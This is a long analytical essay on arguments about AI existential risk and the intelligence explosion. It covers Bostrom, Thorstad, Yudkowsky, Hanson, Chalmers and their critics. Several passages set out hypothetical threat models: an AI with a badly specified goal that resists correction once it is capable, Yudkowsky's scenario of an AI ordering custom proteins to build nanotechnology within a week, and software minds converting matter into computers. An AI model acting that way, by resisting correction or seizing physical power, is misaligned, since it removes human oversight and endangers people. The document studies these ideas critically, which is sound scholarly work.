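Step 1 of the value argument is close to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. Many people reject it. They may think that failing to create a person doesn't wrong that person, and that extinction is bad mainly for the people it kills.

Bostrom concedes that this makes a large difference. If only present people count, and none of them will live to see space settled, extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of them. He considers that comparable with world poverty, hunger and disease, so it is very important but not overriding. For the donor in the example, reducing extinction risk by 1 in 100 million would save, in expectation, about 80 of the 8 billion people now alive, so saving a million people for certain is plainly better. Reducing the risk by one percentage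 point would still save 80 million lives in expectation. People who reject total utilitarianism can therefore care a great deal about AI risk if the risk is substantial and somebody can reduce it noticeably.

Bostrom adds that some people alive today might benefit from a distant future if a technological singularity or a cure for ageing came soon enough. He recognises that this is also a reason to develop technology faster, because people die of old age while they wait. Someone who cares only about present people may therefore reasonably accept more risk to get advanced technology sooner.

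In 2013 Bostrom collected support from other moral views. The philosopher Robert Adams, for example, thought people owe some loyalty to the shared project of humanity's future. People might also have a duty to hand on what earlier generations built. These are good reasons to avoid extinction, but they don't yield a figure like 10¹⁶, and Bostrom acknowledges that the priority of reducing existential risk may vary substantially between moral theories.

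### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the utilitarian ethics but questions the figure of 10¹⁶ lives. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) develops an argument from his earlier *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022). He argues that people who think the risk is high now usually blame powerful new technology, but later centuries will have even more powerful technology, which gives no reason to expect the risk to fall. If it stays at 20% per century, humanity has an 11% chance of lasting another ten centuries, about 1 chance in 70,000 of lasting fifty, and effectively no chance of lasting a billion years.

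His simplest model, which comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, gives every century the same value *v* and the same risk *r*, and treats every existential catastrophe as extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only 4*v*, and at 0.1% it is worth 999*v*.

Suppose someone halves this century's risk from 20% to 10% and leaves later risks alone. Surviving this century is worth five centuries on average (this one and four more), so ten extra percentage points of survival are worth half a century. Halving a risk of 2% is also worth half a century, because survival is then worth fifty centuries and its probability rises by one percentage point. Even removing this century's risk entirely is worth only one century of human life. That is still a great deal, but far less than 10¹⁶ lives. With 8 billion people per century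 and a 20% risk, the value of the donor's reduction of 1 in 100 million falls from 100 million lives to about 400.

Assuming that each century is worth more than the last raises the value of reducing risk only a little. If the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times as much as this one, the twentieth four hundred times, and so on, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is still worth less than five present centuries. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, responds to a related paper, arguing that very advanced technology might create enormous welfare in a short time, so even a doomed humanity could have a hugely valuable future. That is possible, but it requires a much larger jump in value than steady growth provides.

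A better reply is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which the risk will drop. Thorstad calculates what it would then be worth to cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. The values below are in present centuries:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
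| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

(His prose gives 160 for a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and his own table give 16.)

The danger has to be brief as well as temporary, because humanity would be very unlikely to survive fifty such centuries whatever anyone did in this one. To recover Bostrom's figure of a billion years, the later risk would have to fall to about 1 in 10 million per century, and even then humanity would have only a 37% chance of lasting that long. If the danger lasted two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then add about 160,000 centuries to humanity's expected future.

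Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. He finds the hope that humanity will grow wiser too vague to support a drop of this size. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies might spend more on safety, but his model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most pessimists blame technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but asteroids are not the main concern.

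Thorstad leaves aside the reason most relevant here, that AI might end the dangerous period, because it raises too many questions for a single paper. Building the first superintelligence could be a danger that people face only once, and if it went well, the superintelligence might guard against most other dangers. Bostrom mentions superintelligent foresight among his reasons for expecting a technologically mature civilisation to be safe. Thorstad's objection therefore leaves the value argument dependent on a forecast about AI.

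The strength of this argument depends on how likely the forecast is to be right. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of lasting a billion years. If the 160,000-century case has a 1% chance of being right, it still contributes 1,600 centuries to the expected value. At 1 in 100,000, it contributes only 1.6, which is no longer astronomical. Anyone who relies on AI to justify the higher probability has to believe that a superintelligence could become powerful enough to prevent nearly every later catastrophe. Such a system could also cause a permanent catastrophe, a possibility Bostrom had already included among his "shrieks".

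## Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter in Global Catastrophic Risks and Hanson's reply

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom gave reasons to care about AI but wrote only a few sentences on how a superintelligence might go wrong. Yudkowsky gave a much longer account in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković.

*Global Catastrophic Risks* has 26 contributors and four parts. The first part covers ways of thinking about catastrophe and includes a chapter on public policy by the judge Richard Posner. In the part on nature, Michael Rampino writes about super-volcanoes, William Napier about comets and asteroids, and Arnon Dar about exploding stars and cosmic rays. The editors placed AI in the part on unintended consequences, with chapters on climate change, social collapse, pandemics (by the virologist Edwin Kilbourne) and physics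 experiments (by the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek). The last part, on hostile acts, covers nuclear war, terrorism, engineered disease, nanotechnology and totalitarian government.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the 38-page chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit, and held no university post. In a draft, Yudkowsky (2006) says he could find no major works on the subject to cite. He thought AI researchers avoided it because failed promises of human-level machines had embarrassed their field. He names as an exception the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which mentions Good's intelligence explosion. The chapter's inclusion in the book therefore shows that the editors took the danger seriously, but not that AI researchers did.

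### Minds unlike human ones

Yudkowsky begins with the danger that people will "conclude too early that they understand" AI. People evolved to predict other people by imagining themselves in the other person's place. He thinks this habit misleads them about machines even when they know better, and he cites a 1996 experiment by Justin Barrett and Frank Keil. Their subjects said they believed that God can attend to many things at once, but when they retold stories in which God saved people from drowning, they described God as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Other subjects heard the same stories about a computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. These subjects made the same mistake, but to a lesser degree.

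Human brains all follow nearly the same design, whereas "AI" covers any design that works. Yudkowsky writes that two AI systems might be less alike than a person and a petunia. Nobody can therefore infer from a machine's intelligence alone that it will be kind or hostile, and he criticizes pessimists as much as optimists on this point. He uses the name Giant Cheesecake Fallacy for the mistake of concluding that an AI will do something because it could. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of them. One of his examples of the fallacy is the argument that a powerful AI could wipe out humanity and therefore would.

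But the range of possible minds is weak evidence about which ones people will build, because developers don't pick designs at random. Today's leading systems learn first from enormous amounts of human writing, which makes them more like people, at least in how they talk, than most possible minds. It is hard to tell how deep the likeness goes, and Barrett and Keil's result is a reason to distrust first impressions.

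Yudkowsky argues that an AI that could kill people would do so if it were merely indifferent to them. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", he writes, but people are made of atoms that it could use for something else. This generalises Bostrom's example of the solar system turned into a calculator, but it assumes that the machine has a goal with no natural stopping point. Yudkowsky says more about how people might give it such a goal by accident than about how likely they are to do so.

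### Technical and philosophical failure

One kind of accident is a philosophical failure, in which the builders make what they intended but it turns out to be the wrong thing. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who writes communism into a machine's goals, sincerely believing that it will make people happier. That belief is a prediction and may be false. A machine that valued communism itself, rather than people's happiness, would have no reason to abandon communism on learning that it made people miserable.

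In a technical failure, the code does not do what its builders think it does. In 2001 the AI researcher Bill Hibbard suggested training machines to recognise happiness in human faces and voices, then building what they learned into more powerful machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence might satisfy such a detector by filling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

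Yudkowsky supported the objection with a story about the US Army that he admits may be apocryphal. Researchers used half of a set of 200 photographs to train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it sorted the other half perfectly but failed the Pentagon's own tests. All the photographs with tanks came from cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Hibbard replied that the comparison does not apply to reinforcement learning in general, where a system learns from rewards. He had by then replaced his proposal with one in which people's expressions of agreement correct the machine's idea of happiness.

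The argument doesn't depend on the tank story being true, because systems that work in training and fail in new conditions are common. It is harder to say whether the builders would notice the fault in time. While an AI is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so a faulty detector and a sound one lead to the same behaviour. The behaviour differs once the AI can make smiles in some other way, and by then it may be able to resist correction. A gradual rise in its abilities would probably give the builders some warning, so Yudkowsky's case for catastrophe depends heavily on his argument that its abilities could rise quickly.

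### Fermi's pile

Scientific discoveries help people make further discoveries, but the human brain has hardly changed in ten thousand years. An AI could rewrite the part of itself that makes discoveries, so Yudkowsky concludes that it might improve far more abruptly than science has. He also points out that natural selection gradually made the human brain about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, with a prefrontal cortex about six times as large, yet the practical effects were disproportionately large. This is decent evidence that modest changes in design can bring large gains in ability, although humans also needed thousands of years of shared knowledge to go from living in caves to building skyscrapers.

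His best-known comparison is with the first nuclear reactor. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team was building it by stacking graphite and uranium under the stands of a Chicago stadium. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other nuclei. Whether the reaction grows or dies out depends on *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The table shows what happens to 1,000 initial fissions at the two values of *k* that Yudkowsky contrasts.

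| Generations later | *k* = 0.9994 | *k* = 1.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 549 | 1,822 |
| 10,000 | 2 or 3 | about 403,000 |

Fermi had calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. The team finished layer 57, and the next day Fermi slowly withdrew the neutron-absorbing control rods. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, reports that the radioactivity then doubled every two minutes. After 28 minutes it had risen about 16,000-fold, and he shut the pile down.

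Yudkowsky, who retold the story in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, draws two lessons from it. The first is that slow progress in AI research does not mean that an AI would improve itself slowly, since the pile took years to build but the reaction ran at the speed of neutrons. The second is that a small, ordinary addition can have a large effect, since the physicists added material at a steady pace until the reaction could sustain itself.

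That second lesson is a good answer to the argument that AI has helped with AI research for years without a runaway and so never will run away. But it does not mean that the change must come without warning. Below the threshold, one fission leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*) fissions, including itself. That is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and nearly 1,700 when it is 0.9994. Physicists can therefore measure a large difference between a pile close to the threshold and one far below it. If AI works in the same way, the amount of further progress each improvement leads to should rise noticeably before the process sustains itself.

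The comparison also assumes that *k* stays constant. In a fission pile it nearly does, because neutrons are much alike and a few minutes of fission uses up almost none of the uranium. Improvements to an AI system vary in size and difficulty, and researchers tend to find the easy ones first, so a process that began with *k* above 1 could drop below it. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* likewise objects that self-improvement is more complicated than a chain reaction. Even a *k* that stays above 1 does not by itself produce an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. The reaction in Fermi's pile kept doubling every two minutes, and the doublings did not speed up. For them to come faster in AI, *k* would have to rise, or each generation would have to take less time, as the AI got better.

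The reaction's two-minute doubling time was slow by nuclear standards because, at a *k* of 1.0006, it could not grow without the small share of neutrons that emerge after a delay. Had *k* been another 0.65% higher, the reaction could have grown without them, too fast for people to control by hand. Fermi knew this threshold and stopped well short of it. AI developers have no comparable theory. This ignorance makes Yudkowsky's worry more reasonable, but it also means he cannot show that AI will cross a similar threshold. He presents it as his opinion that sharp jumps are the most probable case.

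Yudkowsky adds that assuming a large jump is the cautious choice, since safety work done for a fast takeoff should still be useful in a slow one. That seems right for technical research but less clearly so for strategy. He wanted careful builders to get the first powerful AI right before anyone else built one. Hurrying to be first makes sense if the first system determines the outcome, but otherwise it mostly adds pressure to a race.

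### Hanson's case from economic history

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wrote the volume's chapter on social collapse. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in a series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for a very fast rise in an AI's abilities. The book also contains a 2011 in-person debate and Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report on the returns to self-improvement.

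Yudkowsky and Hanson both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost without precedent, and that someone should be working on making it friendly. They differed most over how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

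This would be a local takeoff, in which one project pulls ahead of the rest of the world combined. Hanson expected a global takeoff instead, with growth speeding up across the whole economy and no project far ahead of its rivals. Based on earlier jumps in growth, he thought the economy might come to double about every month, compared with roughly every fifteen years now. According to Haggstrom (2013), Hanson expected people to copy human minds cheaply into software, with vast effects on the labour market, while Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that an AI could improve itself enough to take over the world within weeks or even hours.

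Hanson made his case with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements secret until it can suddenly dominate most industries. Few investors would believe the plan. Yet the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came close to trying it, although he did not seek to dominate industries. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build better tools for building tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools do not seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools.

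Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few key insights. These improvements usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, so a secretive project cuts itself off from them. He listed conditions that would let one competitor pull far ahead, such as quality that depends on a few crucial choices, or early wins that make later wins easier. Information leaks and shared technical standards make such a lead less likely because they let rivals copy the leader. He thought the winners from farming and industry had a much smaller advantage over their rivals than the first life on Earth had, mainly because information leaked more easily by then.

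Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was incomplete because better tools helped Engelbart's team but did not improve the brains that designed them. He also rejected the comparison with farming and industry, since whether AI belongs in that series was the point in dispute. The closest precedent he could find was the first self-copying molecule. An observer who had watched only stars form and burn out for billions of years, he argued, would have had no trend from which to predict animals.

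This shows that trends can break, but not how to tell which innovation will break them. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky relied on concepts he had invented himself, while economists had tested theirs against many cases over decades. That is a fair point about the burden of proof, though none of the economists' cases involved researchers that a company could redesign and copy.

Yudkowsky also argued that an AI that used its ideas to improve itself would have a growth curve that was either flat or "FOOM", because gentle growth would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. But many different rates of diminishing returns would slow growth without stopping it, so more than these two outcomes are possible.

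### Local and global takeoff in 2026

Muehlhauser (2016) quotes Hanson's later description of the local scenario, in which a small team with tiny resources by global standards finds one big innovation in AI software. That innovation quickly leads the team to several more, until its AI outdoes the rest of the world combined at key tasks of theft or innovation. AI has not developed this way so far. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all large companies with vast computing resources, have models near the frontier, and the best downloadable Chinese models are only some months behind.

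According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said he would change his mind if he saw "big, lumpy innovations" that made a large difference to a system's performance. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, is a plausible example, and Yudkowsky would expect a single idea to matter that much. But Google researchers published it in 2017 and their competitors built on it, and Hanson would expect an innovation to spread that quickly.

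Hanson was wrong to expect brain emulation to be the route to advanced AI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation, which makes his 2008 position less relevant, and that the AI researcher Paul Christiano has since become the main defender of gradual takeoff. Even Christiano gives fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Yudkowsky has written that deep learning progressed faster and earlier than it did in the picture he had defended against Hanson.

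The spread of capability so far is weak evidence about what happens after AI takes over most AI research, which is the period Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival when automation makes its research ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same point six months later, the leader has made five years' worth of progress at the old pace, so the gap in ability may be enormous even though the lead in time hasn't changed. Whether the gap grows that large depends on the factors Hanson listed in 2008, especially how quickly rivals can copy the new methods or buy access to the leader's AI. Companies also keep some of their strongest models to themselves, so public comparisons may understate a lead.

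The threshold may also be blurred. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from people doing almost all of the research to AI doing most of it. Rivals have time to keep up if companies move through that range over several years, but they may not if the last part takes weeks.

### Craters and arguments

Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can look up the annual probability of an AI catastrophe, as they can for asteroid strikes. Nor can anyone rule one out with a precise and well-confirmed model, as physicists can for a proposed disaster in a particle accelerator. He says this makes AI catastrophes "more worrisome, not less". But poor evidence is as consistent with a small risk as with a large one.

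Writers on natural risks start from past events. The impacts Napier discusses left craters, and Rampino's chapter covers eruptions that left layers of ash, such as that of Toba, in Sumatra, some 74,000 years ago. Scientists disagree about how badly an eruption of that size would affect people today, but they can date the ash, estimate how often such eruptions occur and test their climate models against smaller eruptions. Yudkowsky drew on a psychology experiment, a story about tanks that may be untrue, a comparison with chimpanzees and an analogy with a nuclear reactor. The experiment is about how people think, and none of the rest measures how fast an AI would improve or how often its goals would go wrong. An informal survey at an Oxford conference in 2008 produced probabilities for AI, but they were the participants' guesses.

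Yudkowsky explained the mechanism better than Good or Vinge had. His chapter traces a route from a badly chosen goal, through a test that fails to expose it, to a machine too capable to correct, and readers can ask at each step whether it would really happen. The account is weakest at the end, where the AI acquires physical power. Yudkowsky imagines it solving the protein folding problem, ordering custom proteins from laboratories by courier and using them to build nanotechnology, all within about a week, and he says this is just something he thought of. In 2020 the AI system AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, and no such nanotechnology followed. This doesn't refute the scenario, because AlphaFold couldn't make plans of its own, but it suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the later steps, which the chapter covers least.

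## Chalmers's 2010 argument and the philosophers' replies

David Chalmers, already well known for his work on consciousness, published *The Singularity* in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. He stated the most important step of Good's argument, which Good had left unstated, and arranged the whole argument so that a critic would have to say which part was wrong. Chalmers regretted that most discussion of the subject had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops, and he hoped to interest other academics.

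### The three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than any person, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. His argument runs as follows:

1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow within decades.
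4. So there will be AI++ within centuries.

Every line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them. Chalmers defines the term narrowly because the conclusion would be nearly trivial if a defeater were anything that might prevent superintelligence.

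The long timescales make the premises easier to defend. Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI before about 2040, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100. But the long timescales also weaken the conclusion. If AI++ came thirty years after AI+, the argument would succeed without an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, with years of progress compressed into months.

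Chalmers bases his claim that people will build AI mainly on brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be AI. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should produce it faster. The philosopher John Searle had objected that a simulated brain might understand nothing. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, which is reasonable here because a machine that only behaved like a brilliant weapons designer would be just as dangerous as one that understood its work.

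The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the AI. Some methods offer no obvious way to make it more intelligent. A more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent, and Chalmers notes that better sex does not produce genius babies. With machine learning, though, developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Chalmers thought at least one method that could be improved in this way would be available, and the AI industry has relied on machine learning rather than emulation.

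### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers supports the step from AI+ to AI++ with an induction, a proof that establishes a starting case and then shows that each case leads to the next. The induction relies on the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the best human designers score 100 on some measure of intelligence and build a machine that scores 110. Because the machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, it can design a system that scores 10% higher than their best, or 121. That system can design one that scores about 133, and so on. After 49 generations the score passes 10,000, a hundred times the human level, which is one of the thresholds Chalmers suggests for superintelligence.

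The thesis only has to hold for, say, a hundred generations and within one family of designs.

This induction does not specify how long each generation takes, however. If every generation takes a year, intelligence grows by a steady 10% a year for half a century, which is fast but does not accelerate. Chalmers gets the acceleration from a separate assumption that each new machine also thinks twice as fast as its designer. If the first machine needs two years to design a successor, the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, and they all fit into four years, however many there are. Physical limits would stop the process at some point. Forethought has since published a mathematical analysis that confirms how much depends on this assumption, because growth can head for infinity at a fixed date only if the time needed for each round of improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero.

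Many psychologists and philosophers doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, so Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't assume it is. This version requires one ability that amplifies itself, perhaps programming, and other abilities that increase with it. It is better because it makes clear that an explosion in programming ability would matter to the rest of the world only if something like scientific or military ability also increased.

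### What could prevent an explosion

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into kinds, and keeps the word "defeater" for those that involve circumstances or motives:

- **Structural obstacles.** Perhaps no ability keeps amplifying itself. People might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, or unable to build anything cleverer than themselves, or the gains might shrink with each generation.
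- **Weak correlation.** Machines might become ever better programmers without getting any better at solving scientific problems, waging war or making peace.
- **Circumstances.** A global war might end technological progress, or energy might run short.
- **Motives.** Governments might ban the research, or an AI+ system might work out that creating a successor was against its own interests.

Among the structural obstacles, Chalmers takes diminishing returns most seriously. He replies that small differences between designers seem to produce large differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who was not very different from an average person but whose designs led to the computer, while the average person's led to nothing important.

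Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion. When he talked with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that their government would not stop the research, because a foreign power might then get there first. Vinge had made the same argument about bans in 1993.

Chalmers mentions a cure for every known disease and the end of the human race as possible results of an intelligence explosion. He thinks the values of the early AI systems are especially important because those systems might pass their values on to their successors.

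### The 2012 symposium

The same journal published 26 responses. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers counted about fifteen as favourable or at least sympathetic, three as mildly sceptical and about seven as wholly sceptical. The journal had invited the contributors, so these numbers are a poor guide to what philosophers in general believed.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that a series of ever smaller gains approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that he had defined each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount. That is correct, but it leaves open whether such generations will exist. McDermott also doubted that anyone could extend a single method indefinitely. Chalmers agreed, but expected cleverer systems to find new methods. Even if they found no more, he argued, they could still achieve a great deal by running faster and in greater numbers. He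 imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years.

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary AI can never lead to AI++, because an ordinary computer can compute only what a Turing machine can and cannot create anything that goes beyond this limit. Chalmers replied that intelligence varies enormously within the limit, from mice to Einstein, and that there is no reason to think people are near the top. This reply seems decisive, since AI++ as Chalmers defines it doesn't have to compute anything a Turing machine can't.

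Robin Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. He argued that something like AI++ might come about anyway, since average IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade and culture keeps developing. Chalmers pointed out that three points a decade adds up to only 90 points in three centuries, far less than the gap between a mouse and a person.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom were more sympathetic, but they found a weakness in the argument from evolution. Even if intelligent life arose on only one planet in a trillion trillion, the only beings who could wonder about it would live on that planet, so their having evolved does not show that intelligence is easy to produce. Chalmers granted that this objection and worries about complexity raised enough doubt to give the argument from evolution a secondary role.

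Chalmers found it "a mild disappointment" that no commentator had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, on which he thought the whole argument might depend. One of the most interesting responses came instead from a teacher in the audience at a talk in Berkeley. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a "superteacher", someone better than every existing teacher, could produce an even better teacher, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen, and Chalmers suggested that people may not know how to train the first superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. He thought AI design might differ on both points, but anyone who relies on Good's argument has to show that it does.

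### Speed and intelligence

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter agreed with Chalmers on nearly everything but asked what would explode. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a society of software minds living in a simulated world. If faster computers speed up the minds and their world together, the inhabitants notice no change, because their clocks speed up too. People outside see the activity speed up until they can't follow it, and it may eventually look like random noise. Speed has then exploded without either group observing an explosion of intelligence.

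Speeding up only the minds helps them more, because it gives them longer to think about each observation. But there may be a limit to what anyone can conclude from a given amount of information, and in some tasks the limit is low. In noughts and crosses, for example, thinking faster doesn't help a player who already plays perfectly.

Hutter and his colleague Shane Legg had earlier defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and scored it between zero and one. This definition gives intelligence a maximum, which seems to make an explosion impossible, but a change of scale can bring the explosion back. If a chess program's score *I* rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and then to 0.999, the gains are tiny, but measured as 1/(1 − *I*), the same scores are 10, 100 and 1,000. Hutter finds the original scale more natural for chess, but adds that a tiny advantage might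 still decide who wins a competition, and so who holds power.

The distinction matters less for existential risk, because an explosion could threaten people without an unlimited rise in intelligence. Hutter describes an "outward" explosion, in which software minds turn more and more matter into computers. People would compete for resources with something faster than they are, and would eventually have nowhere to flee. This requires speed, growing numbers and a demand for more hardware. But Hutter gives little reason to think that the minds would meet no effective resistance early on. He also considers an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of hardware implausible, even with better algorithms, but offers hardly any argument for this. Advocates of a software explosion now think it is possible.

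### One word for several hypotheses

*Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a Springer book edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, also included both supporters and critics. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel defended the idea of an intelligence explosion that would take machines to at least a hundred to a thousand times human intelligence. Theodore Modis warned that rapid growth usually levels off. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman reported on a panel of AI researchers who regretted the attention paid to radical long-term outcomes.

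The editors define a singularity hypothesis as a claim that the growth of a specified quantity will accelerate and that this acceleration will cause a break in human history. Their plural title is apt because people who disagree about "the singularity" may have different quantities in mind, or different ideas of how long the acceleration must last.

Population growth shows why it matters how long fast growth lasts. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of population figures. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) notes that the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. On that day a little over 8 billion people were alive. The population had grown extremely fast for much of the twentieth century, but its growth slowed.

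### Thorstad's five doubts about growth

David Thorstad, whose objection to Bostrom's value argument also depended on growth over long periods, did what Chalmers had hoped the 2012 commentators would do. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may come close to the human level. He denies that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours. He points out that this is a demanding claim, since even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold rise would take twenty years.

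He starts with the burden of proof. He argues that very few things grow at an accelerating rate for long, so it isn't enough to show that an explosion is possible or to offer a few suggestive considerations. A commenter on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a digest of the paper on a web forum, replied that economic growth has itself accelerated over the very long run, so a further acceleration would not be extraordinary. That history makes a new burst of growth less surprising but, as von Foerster's curve illustrates, does not show that the growth would last.

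Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s, though stricter regulation probably explains part of the fall. His most relevant example comes from a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The doublings continued between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry increased its research effort about eighteen-fold. Thorstad adds that the difficulty lies in the problem rather than the researchers, so machines would face it too.

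Bottlenecks could also slow an intelligence explosion. If developers can speed up only nine-tenths of a process, the whole process can never run more than ten times faster. Mines, factories and power stations might still limit the gains from better software.

Physical limits will eventually end any growth. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them together creates heat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These facts are good evidence that one kind of progress is running out, but weaker evidence about AI as a whole, because they don't show how far away the other limits are. Chalmers had argued that evolution is unlikely to have stopped just short of the greatest possible intelligence, and Thorstad gives no reason to think it did.

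Finally, Thorstad doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to computing resources. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, which found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear improvements.

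Some of these results depend on the choice of scale. In chess, a 400-point rise in Elo rating means tenfold better odds of beating a given opponent, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. This does not show that intelligence has grown exponentially, because nobody has shown that either rating or odds is the right measure of it. The chess and Go figures are therefore not enough to determine whether returns are diminishing, which would require knowing how much research a better system can do.

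### Why Thorstad finds Chalmers and Bostrom unconvincing

Chalmers's direct evidence for the proportionality thesis is the comparison between Turing and an average person. Thorstad objects that the comparison describes a single, unusually favourable moment, when the easiest discoveries in computing had not yet been made. A critic can accept that the thesis held in the 1940s and deny that it will hold through dozens of generations of machines. The comparison also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was but did not invent the computer.

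Chalmers could drop intelligence from his argument and refer only to design ability, as his restatement allows. But Thorstad is right that Turing's machines are no evidence that better designers build better designers, because those machines could not design anything. Chalmers explained clearly what would have to be true for his argument to succeed, but he gave almost no evidence that it is true.

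In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom modeled the speed of progress as depending on the effort applied and on how strongly the problem resists it. Thorstad considers each of Bostrom's reasons for expecting the resistance to stay low. He finds some plausible but modest, such as training a system on a larger library. He argues that others, such as a single insight that leads straight to superintelligence, only restate the hope that an explosion will happen. Bostrom also described a system whose capacity doubles every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, which he said was roughly in line with Moore's law and advances in software. But Bloom's figures show that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant.

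### Can automated research keep up with harder ideas?

Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author replied to Thorstad and other sceptics in a draft paper, which they announced in *rebooting the singularity*. They argue that a weak version of the hypothesis is much easier to support than the strong one and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar position. It treats the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could change AI systems in ways that matter for safety within a short time.

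The commenter on the digest made the most direct objection. Thorstad had claimed in a blog post, though not in the published paper, that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, the doublings must slow down, even when machines do all the research. This claim is mistaken, because the amount of research may grow faster than the difficulty.

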